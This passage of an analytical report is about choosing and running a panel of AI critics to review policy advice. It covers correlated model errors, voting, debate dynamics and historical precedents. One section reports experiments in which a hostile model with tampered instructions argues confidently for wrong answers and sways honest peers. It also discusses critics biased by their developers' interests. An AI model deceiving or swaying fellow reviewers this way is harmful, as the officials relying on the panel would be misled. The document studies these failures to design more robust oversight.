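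Some of that distance reflects only which characters a model uses most. To remove this part, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distance again, and subtracted what the shuffled versions could explain. The remainder reflects how models order their text. The researchers then compared this remainder with how often models failed the same questions, using ten separate sets of test questions.

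The corrected agreement fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. Similarity of meaning is the more obvious thing to compare, but the corrected agreement barely changed with it, from 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning to 0.139 among those furthest apart. Officials who choose models whose sample answers seem to express different views may therefore get no protection against shared errors.

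This approach is promising, but it is too early to rely on it. After the researchers allowed for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was a modest −0.216, though it was negative on all ten sets of questions. Even the most distant pairs shared more failures than expected by chance. The shuffling step is essential. Without it, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure, so anyone who compressed the raw answers would tend to pick the wrong critics. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a panel of distant models performs better.

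### Open-ended answers and advice

Critics write prose rather than choose from a list of options, so it matters whether models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American developer, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

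The similarity scores probably exaggerate how alike the models' answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% exceeded the study's main threshold for similarity. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also don't dispute the river, which appeared in about 80% of their own models' answers. They object that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

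The trend over time is less clear than for errors. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures. Individual models became more repetitive. Different models grew further apart in wording and detailed content, but closer in overall meaning. The paper describes current models as saying similar things in different words. Three critics could therefore make the same four objections in reports that look quite different. The officials should group the objections by claim before counting how many separate criticisms they have.

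*IDEAFix* (2026) comes closer to advice. It gave creative briefs to models from several providers and found that their proposals were alike and leaned heavily towards digital and technological innovation. Prompts meant to increase originality produced some rarer ideas, but the proposals stayed similar overall. This result may not carry over unchanged to questions of foreign policy or business strategy, but a similar tendency would matter for the two-year limit. If all three critics treat evasion as a problem for better monitoring technology, they may all overlook the option of using licensing at home instead.

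To test for this, the officials can ask each candidate, before it sees the memo, what the government should do about the race to build larger AI systems, and repeat the question several times in fresh sessions. If every candidate recommends a mutual limit for the same reasons as the adviser, the panel may still find errors of detail, but it is unlikely to question the basic approach. Such agreement does not show that the approach is wrong, because competent advisers also agree when a policy is good.

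Running one model several times is a much weaker safeguard. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In one, 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents free to write any short story repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". All of these agents were Claude models, so the examples are not evidence about models from different developers. They do suggest that three copies of one critic would begin with similar ideas and would probably miss the same flaws.

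### Why models converge

Researchers have proposed several causes of this similarity besides overlapping training data, and the evidence does not yet distinguish between them. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) lists shared alignment methods and the repeated use of synthetic data (text written by other models). *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that developers train their models on the same task, predicting the next piece of text. This rewards models for learning common patterns, which may push independent models towards the same few likely answers.

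Some results suggest that post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may contribute to the similarity. Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. According to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, response habits emerge when developers train a model on example answers, and later training on people's preferences changes some of these habits.

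Training on another model's outputs would explain the otherwise puzzling pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest such training and shared data pipelines as possible reasons for the overlap they found, but they call the exact causes unclear because developers keep training details private. Text Unicorn and Palmyra could make nearly identical errors because of such training or because they share a base model, and outsiders cannot tell which.

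The role of architecture is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture shared more errors, but Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that differences in architecture may not be enough to make models diverse. Many of the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so the architecture label there probably reflects a shared base model as well as a shared design.

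What the officials can do depends on why the models miss the loophole. If the models learned from the same literature, it may help to give one critic different documents, such as technical papers on how developers split a training run between sites. If the problem is a habit from post-training, different instructions might help. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more varied in meaning. But this kind of variety barely predicted shared failure in Tieman and Markou's data, so more varied objections may not mean fewer shared blind spots.

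### The missing answer key, and a checklist

All three error measures require knowing which answers are wrong, and nobody knows that about the two-year limit. The officials could still count how often the critics agree, since only the chance term in CAPA needs an answer key. But they could not tell whether the critics agree because the limit is a good idea or because they share a mistake. Compression distance needs no key, but Tieman and Markou could validate it only against tests that had one. Either way, the officials have to assume that models that make different errors on exam questions will also make different errors on arms control.

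The failures also differ because a critic that misses the loophole writes nothing about it, whereas a model that fails a multiple-choice question gives a wrong answer that a researcher can compare with another model's. For a panel, the closest equivalent to a shared wrong answer is two critics missing the same flaw, which the officials can measure only where they already know the flaw is there.

The officials can still use these measures to reject poor combinations. A reasonable procedure is:

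1. Exclude the advisor's own family. Ask each supplier which base model it started from and whether it trained on another model's outputs. If a candidate gives almost all the same wrong answers as the advisor, assume that they are related whatever the supplier says.
2. Shortlist the most accurate of the remaining models. A much weaker model can be an extra critic but should not replace a strong one.
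3. Give the advisor and the shortlisted models the same proxy questions, which are questions with known answers that stand in for the unresolved one. Treaty texts and the results of past negotiations are better material than general knowledge.
4. Make the questions hard. With 100 questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the margin of error on their agreement is still about ten percentage points either way. If each model fails 10% of the questions and the failures are independent, it takes 10,000 questions to collect those 100.
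5. Compare each candidate with the advisor first, then compare the candidates with one another. Use the corrected agreement if enough other models have answered the same questions to estimate h.
6. If two candidates are otherwise equal, prefer the one at a greater compression distance from the rest, with the shuffling correction. Do not choose on similarity of meaning.
7. Ask each finalist the unresolved question before it sees the memo. If they all give the advisor's answer for the advisor's reasons, add a human specialist who disagrees with it.
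8. Count repeated runs of one model as one critic.
9. Record the exact version of every model, and repeat the comparison when a developer replaces one.

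## How much each additional critic adds

Once the officials have a shortlist, they have to decide how many critics to use. Experiments on computer programs and AI models suggest that critics' mistakes are far from independent, so the benefit of each extra critic shrinks quickly. If the mistakes were independent, three or four critics would catch almost every serious flaw. A mixed panel can still be worthwhile, partly because it limits the damage that one bad critic can do.

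### Missed flaws

Suppose each critic has a 0.4 chance of missing a given serious flaw in the memo. If the critics miss flaws independently, the chance that three critics all miss that flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064.

Now suppose that 20% of serious flaws lie in a shared blind spot, where every critic misses them, and that a single critic still misses 0.4 of all flaws. The blind spot accounts for 0.2 of that, and the rest must come from the other 80% of flaws. If m is the chance that a critic misses one of those:

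0.4 = 0.2 + 0.8 × m, so m = 0.25

If critics miss these other flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a serious flaw is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125

Extra critics shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged, so no number of critics can get below 0.20.

| Number of critics | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
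| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.201 |

With the blind spot, the second critic lowers the chance of a miss by 15 percentage points, the third by less than 4 and the fourth by less than 1. After three critics, the officials would do better to find someone who does not share the blind spot. A human specialist who caught only half of all flaws, independently of the critics, would cut the chance of a miss from 0.21 to about 0.11.

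Both columns start at 0.4, so testing critics one at a time cannot reveal a blind spot. The officials also need to know how often two critics miss the same flaw, which they can learn from seeded errors. If one critic misses 40% of them and a pair jointly misses 25%, the blind spot's share s must satisfy two equations:

s + (1 − s) × m = 0.40

s + (1 − s) × m² = 0.25

The solution is s = 0.2 and m = 0.25, as in the example.

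Real blind spots are probably not this complete. If each critic had a 10% chance of catching a flaw in the difficult fifth, and still missed 40% of flaws overall, three critics together would miss 16% of flaws and ten would miss 7%. Adding critics would help, but it would take ten to do roughly as well as three independent ones.

### Averages and majorities

The officials may also ask the critics for numbers, such as the probability that at least two rival states would sign. Averaging several estimates cancels some of their errors, but only the part that the critics do not share. Suppose that the estimates are equally accurate, each with variance V (the average squared error), and that the errors of every pair have the same correlation. The variance of the average of n estimates is then:

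V × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) ÷ n

For k independent critics it would be V ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent critics that would do as well:

effective number of critics = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Five critics correlated at 0.5 are worth about 1.67 independent ones. As more critics are added, the equivalent number of independent critics approaches 1 ÷ correlation, so even a hundred critics correlated at 0.5 are worth slightly less than 2. If one critic's estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of five would be off by about 9 if they were independent, but by about 15 with this correlation. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.65 between the résumé scores given by models from different companies. At that correlation, five critics would be worth only 1.4 independent ones.

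The benefit of a majority vote also depends on voters erring independently. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to votes between two possible answers. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 68% with five and about 98% with 101. But if all the voters are wrong on the same 20% of questions, the majority can be right at most 80% of the time.

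The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. This could easily happen on a question that misleads most models, and the officials would then see a growing majority in favour of the mistake as they added critics.

There is little reason to vote on objections, because one critic that finds a real flaw, such as a loophole in a two-year limit, is enough. With three independent critics that each miss 40% of flaws, the chance that at least one finds a given flaw is 94%, but the chance that at least two do is only 65%. Ignoring objections raised by only one critic would therefore discard nearly a third of the flaws the panel found. Considering every objection takes more work, because each critic also raises some bad ones that somebody has to sort out.

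### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before LLMs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

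Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed.

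Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Sharing a university did not explain the joint failures, because all the common faults the researchers had examined involved programs from both universities.

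Some of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Either explanation could apply to critics that miss the same loophole without any contact.

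The result led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They objected to the project's small scale and to the 200-case test. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

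Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that counting identical faults does not test independence. A test must check whether programs fail on the same input, because faults that look unrelated can make them do so. Knight and Leveson had found no published test of this kind from the Los Angeles experiment. They added that its 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ than the short specification in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The reply also cites a NASA-led study of 20 programs that rejected independence too, published by Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its co-authors included both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. The reply is partisan, but its statistical point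 seems right.

Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs in their experiment failed independently, but they never claimed that voting was useless. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average. The reply puts the average for three programs that vote at about 40. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, it would have been about 1 if failures were independent. Voting helped a lot, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of roughly 40.

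The officials could make a similar mistake by testing each critic separately and multiplying the miss rates. Very low joint miss rates are also difficult to confirm. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when software has to be extremely reliable. The problem is milder for a panel, but the officials would still need about 300 seeded errors, with no joint misses, to claim with 95% confidence that five critics jointly miss fewer than 1% of flaws.

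### The same test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI models working through five different coding tools. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, there were 429 on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

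Most of the failures came from a geometry mistake that many programs shared. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. Changing the tool helped only a little. Among pairs of imperfect programs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

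The researchers then tried every possible group of three, with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with AI programmers, but much of the drop came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. No group of three failed more than 419 times, because the other two members outvoted the bad one. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419, because it gave very little protection against the mistake that many programs shared.

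Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve models solved 224 programming problems. Taking the majority of five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. The figure was 43% with three solutions, and below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model. A mixed group therefore got more out of voting than copies of one model did, but less than half of what the officials would expect if they assumed independence.

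### Mixed teams of models

A few experiments test mixed teams on questions rather than programs. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, compared three methods in which models discuss a question and revise their answers. They ran each method with teams of a single model and with teams that mixed small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average percentages of correct answers were:

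| Method and material | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| LLM Debate, images and text | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Div-MAD, images and text | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| DMAD, images and text | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Only one mixed team beat the best single-model team, and one tied with it. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing models does not usually improve performance. That is fair for somebody who already knows which model is best, but the officials do not, because nobody can score the critics on the two-year limit. In every row the mixed team came much closer to the best team than to the worst, so for the officials mixing looks like reasonable insurance against choosing a poor model.

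The evidence that larger teams do better is weak. When the researchers increased the number of copies of one model from two to six, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 53.4% to 56.6%, with a dip in between. The samples had only 500 questions, so the whole gain could be chance. The researchers also examined 100 failed discussions and blamed 65 on members reinforcing one another's mistakes, a problem that depends on how the exchange is run. In another 17, a correct answer appeared but the final step failed to select it. A panel can fail the same way if one critic finds the loophole and the officials dismiss it.

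### One bad critic

A critic may also do harm, for example because somebody has tampered with its instructions. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested how one hostile member affects a group of three. The hostile member received a wrong answer and instructions to argue for it confidently. The researchers took the questions that all the honest members had answered correctly at the start, and counted how often at least one of those members was wrong after five rounds.

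| Honest members and questions | No hostile member | One hostile member from the same family | Same, with one honest member from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In the last column, an honest model from another family, gpt-oss-120b, replaced one of the two honest members while the hostile one stayed. On the science questions, this undid about two thirds of the harm caused by the hostile member. On mathematics, the group was steadier than it had been with no hostile member. Some of this improvement may come from including the new model in the rate for honest members. If it is harder to mislead than the model it replaced, the rate falls even if it does nothing to protect the other honest member. The experiment cannot separate the benefit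 of a different family from that of a more capable model.

A newcomer to the group might itself be hostile. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely that must be before the group does better without the newcomer. Using the share of answer changes after the first round that ended in a wrong answer, they put the break-even probability at between 76% and 98%, depending on the models and questions. That is probably too high. In the Llama groups, the honest members' final accuracy was 42% without a newcomer, 71% with an honest one and 22% with a hostile one. An honest newcomer therefore raised accuracy by 29 percentage points and a hostile one lowered it by 20, which gives a break-even probability of 29 ÷ (29 + 20), or 59%.

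Even 59% is much higher than any reasonable estimate of the chance that a given commercial model is hostile. But the hostile member in these tests was crude and acted alone, on questions with checkable answers. A hostile member that argued subtly about the intentions of rival states could do more harm.

### Biased critics with information of their own

A critic can be honest about most things and still be biased, perhaps because its developer plans very large training runs. The officials might have to choose between a biased critic that knows something new and a well-aligned one that mostly repeats what they have already read. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) analyse this choice with a mathematical model of a political leader who consults experts.

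In the model, the best policy is an unknown number x between 0 and 1. The leader has one piece of evidence, a signal that is "yes" with probability x and "no" otherwise. She can consult two experts, one biased and one aligned, who have their own signals and do not have to prove what they tell her. The biased expert's signal is as accurate as hers and independent of it, but he wants a policy some distance from x. The aligned expert wants nearly the same policy as she does, but his signal is less accurate or, in another version, is sometimes a copy of hers. In the officials' case, the leader's evidence corresponds to the advisor's memo and the experts to critics.

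The leader's expected squared error is 1/18 when she has only her own signal. An honest report from the independent expert reduces it to 1/24, a fall of 25%. If the aligned expert's signal is a copy of hers half the time, his honest report reduces it only to 1/20, a fall of 10%. An honest independent expert therefore reduces the error by two and a half times as much.

Whether an expert lies depends on how far a lie would move the decision. With two independent signals, the leader chooses 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so one false report moves her choice by 0.25. An expert who wants a slightly higher policy would overshoot his target by lying. He gains from lying only if his bias is more than half that step, or 0.125. If the leader consults both experts and all three signals are independent, each report moves her choice by only 0.2, and the threshold falls to 0.1.

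When both experts have small biases and consulting them takes little effort, the leader should use both. As the independent expert's bias grows, the leader should drop the aligned expert, whose presence makes it easier for the independent expert to lie without overshooting. She should switch to the aligned expert alone only when the independent expert's bias passes 0.125. The same pattern holds whether the aligned expert has poor information or overlapping information.

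The officials should not follow this advice too literally. The model assumes that experts know their own biases and calculate the effect of each report, but in the earlier test of AI advisors, most advisors by default reported the truth plus a fixed offset. Removing an aligned critic to keep a biased one honest is therefore probably unnecessary for now. The case for independent information is stronger, especially where officials can check an objection themselves. If a critic explains how a state could split a training run, officials can check whether the wording of the limit allows it, even if the critic's developer wanted the proposal to fail. Bias matters much more when the critic estimates how likely rivals are to sign.

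### Deciding how many to use

The right number of critics depends on what officials want from the panel. If they mainly want fewer shared misses, they should check how often pairs of critics miss the same seeded error, and stop adding models when another barely lowers the joint miss rate. Under the first table's assumptions, that happens at three critics. After that, the money is better spent on a specialist or a critic with different documents.

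Protecting a panel against one bad critic requires fewer differences between critics. A critic that says nothing useful does limited harm on a panel of three, since the other two would miss 25% of flaws in the blind-spot example, compared with 21% for all three. A critic that floods the officials with plausible but false objections does more harm, and having two others helps only if the officials can use them to check its claims. The three critics should at least have different developers and base models, because a fault in a shared developer or model could affect more than one of them.

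A mixed panel may also produce a wider range of objections, including different views about how much national lead to give up. None of the experiments above measured this, since their questions all had correct answers. The officials can measure it by grouping objections by claim and recording how many new ones each critic adds. If the third critic raises nothing new about the comparison with licensing, a fourth model of the same kind probably won't either, but all three may have missed the same problem with the comparison.

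## Running the exchange between critics

The three critics can review the memo separately, or they can read one another's objections and reply. Discussion lets the critics correct one another. In experiments, though, it also makes models agree more, and sometimes a model gives up a correct answer that no other model had. The officials should therefore collect written objections from every critic before discussion starts, and keep the discussion short.

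### Whether critics see the advisor's reasoning

If the critics see only the conclusion, that the government should offer a two-year limit, they have to work out what would make it right. They may think of something the advisor missed, and they won't adopt the advisor's framing of the problem just because the argument is well written. But they can't find a faulty step in an argument they haven't read, and they have no particular reason to test, for example, claim 10, that capping single runs stops states from building the dangerous models.

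Some evidence suggests that reading another model's reasoning can make a model's answers less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model answer hard questions and then revise their answers twice. Before each revision, some teams read the other copies' reasoning on the same question, and others read reasoning about unrelated questions. On mathematics, teams of Qwen2.5-7B got 58.8% right after reading relevant reasoning and 63.2% after reading irrelevant reasoning. This evidence is weak because the irrelevant texts may have contained useful arithmetic, and reading another copy's reasoning is different from reviewing an advisor's.

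The officials can get most of both benefits by showing the critics the material in stages. They should keep the answers the finalists gave to the bare question before seeing the memo, then give every critic the memo and the full list of claims. If a critic raised a worry in its first answer but left it out of its review, an official can ask why.

### Writing before reading the other critics

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested mixed teams, with five copies each of two models from different developers. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of its better model. Much of this shortfall probably came from adding a weaker model rather than from discussion, because mixed teams fell short in three of the four comparisons with discussion and in three of the four where members revised alone.

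For a panel of critics, a more useful figure is the share of questions to which at least one member had the right answer. On questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting, it changed as follows:

| Mixed team | At the start | After discussion | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | 74.7% | 65.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama and Ministral | 73.5% | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The teams lost correct answers when they held a discussion but gained some when members revised alone. On mathematics they gained correct answers either way, so discussion does not always cause a loss. If critics behave the same way, an objection that only one of them raised could disappear before an official reads it.

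Mixing models from different developers did not reduce conformity. After discussion, between 65% and 85% of the members of mixed teams gave the answer that had been most common among their colleagues in the previous round, which is similar to most of the single-model teams. The measure overstates conformity somewhat, because it includes members who already held that answer. Conformity was also high in small groups. When copies of Qwen saw two colleagues' answers to a mathematics question, as each critic would in a panel of three, 69% matched the most common one, compared with 73% when they saw nine.

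These were small models, and the researchers ran the mixed teams only once, on 100 questions per subject. They also tried a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. It changed only 2% to 6% of its answers in each round, and discussion raised its accuracy on the academic questions from 86% to 90%. Current critics may therefore hold on to their objections better, although the share of questions with at least one right answer still fell from 93% to 91%.

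The main argument against separate reviews is that critics duplicate each other's work, whereas critics in contact can divide it. Anthropic compared the two approaches on a fairly similar task, finding security flaws in software. Separate agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 21 flaws. A group of 45 that shared a forum found 266, but it processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the separate agents found nine that the much larger group missed. This is a good reason to use both methods, starting with the separate reviews, because critics can't review independently once they have discussed the advice.

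### Assigning a side

A critic with no assigned side may approve the memo because its training rewards agreeing with people. If it is told to attack, it will produce objections whether or not anything is wrong, so officials may discount them.

Research on human groups supports assigned opposition up to a point. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups discussing a business strategy made better recommendations when they had a devil's advocate, a member assigned to attack the proposal, than when they sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the process. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who faced someone playing the part.

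It is unclear what sincerity means for an AI model, but a practical substitute is to have a model argue for the option it recommended before it was assigned a side. If one finalist recommended domestic licensing when it saw only the bare question, it is the natural choice to make the case to the officials for licensing over the limit.

Whoever runs the exchange should assign each critic a side or a task, but probably not a character. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave 23 small models personas before a debate, and accuracy fell. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on school mathematics and 7.3 on common-sense questions, while very different personas lowered it by less. The personas were extreme, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a plain instruction to look for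 problems with inspections.

The best-known case of rival analysis in government shows the risk of using critics who all lean one way. In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency let outside experts write their own estimates of Soviet strategic forces, using the same secret evidence as its own analysts. The historian Richard Pipes led the most famous panel, known as Team B, which examined Soviet objectives. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agency did. Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority, and accused the agency of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

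That criticism of the agency's method was reasonable, and no later event has fully settled what Soviet leaders intended. But some of Team B's claims about weapons did resolve. According to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 article *Team B*, the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that one might have been deployed anyway. A Senate committee that reviewed the exercise in 1978 objected that the panel represented only one side of the debate.

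Such a panel can change an estimate a lot without making it more accurate. The officials can reduce this risk by giving the critics opposing reasons to reject the advice. One critic can argue that the limit is too weak to work, and another that it is more burdensome than the danger justifies. The officials can leave the third without an assigned side and allow it to report that a claim is sound.

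### Why more rounds may add nothing

One theoretical result suggests that discussion without new information is no better than a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) assume that each model gives every possible answer a weight and adds to those weights as it receives the other models' answers. In an invented example, three critics are asked whether at least two rival states would sign, and the right answer is yes.

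1. Each critic starts with 6 units of weight on "yes" and 4 on "no", so it answers "yes" with probability 0.6.
2. All three answer at the same time. Each critic then reads the other two answers and adds one unit of weight for each, which brings its total to 12.
3. Both of the others answer "yes" with probability 0.36, which raises the critic's belief in "yes" to 8/12. They split with probability 0.48, which leaves it at 7/12. Both answer "no" with probability 0.16, which lowers it to 6/12.
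4. The expected belief after the exchange is 0.36 × 8/12 + 0.48 × 7/12 + 0.16 × 6/12, or exactly 0.6.

The critic's belief may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but on average it stays where it began. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In the example, the group's average belief also has this property in every later round.

If the three critics answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 64.8% of the time by Condorcet's arithmetic. When they answer again after the exchange, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but their answers now depend partly on one another, and a majority is right 64.7% of the time. The exchange has not made the majority more accurate, and as *Debate or Vote* puts it, "majority vote does essentially all the work".

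Experiments with small models gave roughly similar results. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. The debate averaged 84.4% and the vote 84.8%, and the debate processed 3.4 times as much text. Teams of different models scored about one point lower when they debated than when they voted.

The result depends on the other critics' beliefs matching the critic's own on average. If the others are better informed, its belief will tend to move towards theirs. The result also depends on the critics counting answers without weighing the reasons for them. A count would leave out, for example, a critic's explanation of how a state could split a training run. Discussion is therefore most useful when the critics know different things.

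### When one critic holds the decisive fact

Most models are poor at using facts that only one member of a group has. Anthropic tested this with what psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts that individual agents held alone showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

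Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the failures came from how the groups shared and used information. Anthropic notes that people have the same trouble: they may never mention a fact that only they know, or may stop pressing it once a consensus has formed.

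The officials could create this situation by accident if they give one critic extra technical papers to correct a shared blind spot, because that critic may then be the only one with the decisive fact. To avoid losing it, each critic should list everything it relied on that is not in the memo, and the officials should send the combined list to all three before the critics discuss anything. This puts each critic closer to the position of the single agent with all the facts.

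### What discussion does to the range of ideas

The martingale result also assumes a fixed set of possible answers, but the possible objections to a policy are not a fixed set. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and studies open-ended tasks, including generating scientific ideas and solving practical problems with household objects. Discussion did improve the answers on these tasks, at least according to an AI judge. With five copies of one model, the average quality score for scientific ideas rose from 69.9 after one round to 78.0 after five.

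The range of ideas narrowed at the same time. The researchers repeated each session and estimated how many distinct ideas five repeats produced, on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimate for the scientific ideas fell from 2.54 after one round to 2.38 after five. When they then used five models from five families, discussion produced fewer distinct ideas than picking the best of five separate answers. The estimates were 3.29 with discussion and 3.41 without it on the scientific task, and 2.63 and 2.89 on the practical one.

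These declines of 4% and 9% are modest, and the prompt may explain part of them because it told each model to combine the best elements of the others' ideas. The officials can instead tell critics to keep distinct objections separate. Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving each model a lasting way of thinking, such as analytical or practical, and showing it only the two answers least like its own. The number of distinct ideas rose to 3.91 and 3.08, higher than with no discussion, and quality hardly changed. A panel of three is too small for this selection, but its members can still have different tasks throughout.

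One exchange seems to be enough in most cases. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Mixed teams also corrected 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams.

### Who writes the summary

The advisor has the most information about the memo, but its summary of the exchange may be biased in the memo's favour. A critic may give its own objections too much space. A separate model avoids both problems but can still leave out a point that only one critic made. A person can make the same omission and takes longer, but is accountable to the ministers.

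*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes two different designs that Microsoft has added to a tool it sells for writing research reports. In the first, Critique, a GPT model from OpenAI writes the report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Claude checks the sources, the evidence for key claims and whether anything is missing, then writes an improved version, which the user receives instead of a list of objections.

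In the second design, Council, a GPT model and Claude each write a complete report on the same question. A separate model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Microsoft gives the user both full reports, so they can check the summary against them. Council is the better design for an unresolved question, because ministers may need to see a disagreement that Critique would hide. But neither model criticises the other's report, so if both make the same mistake, the summary will list it as a point of agreement.

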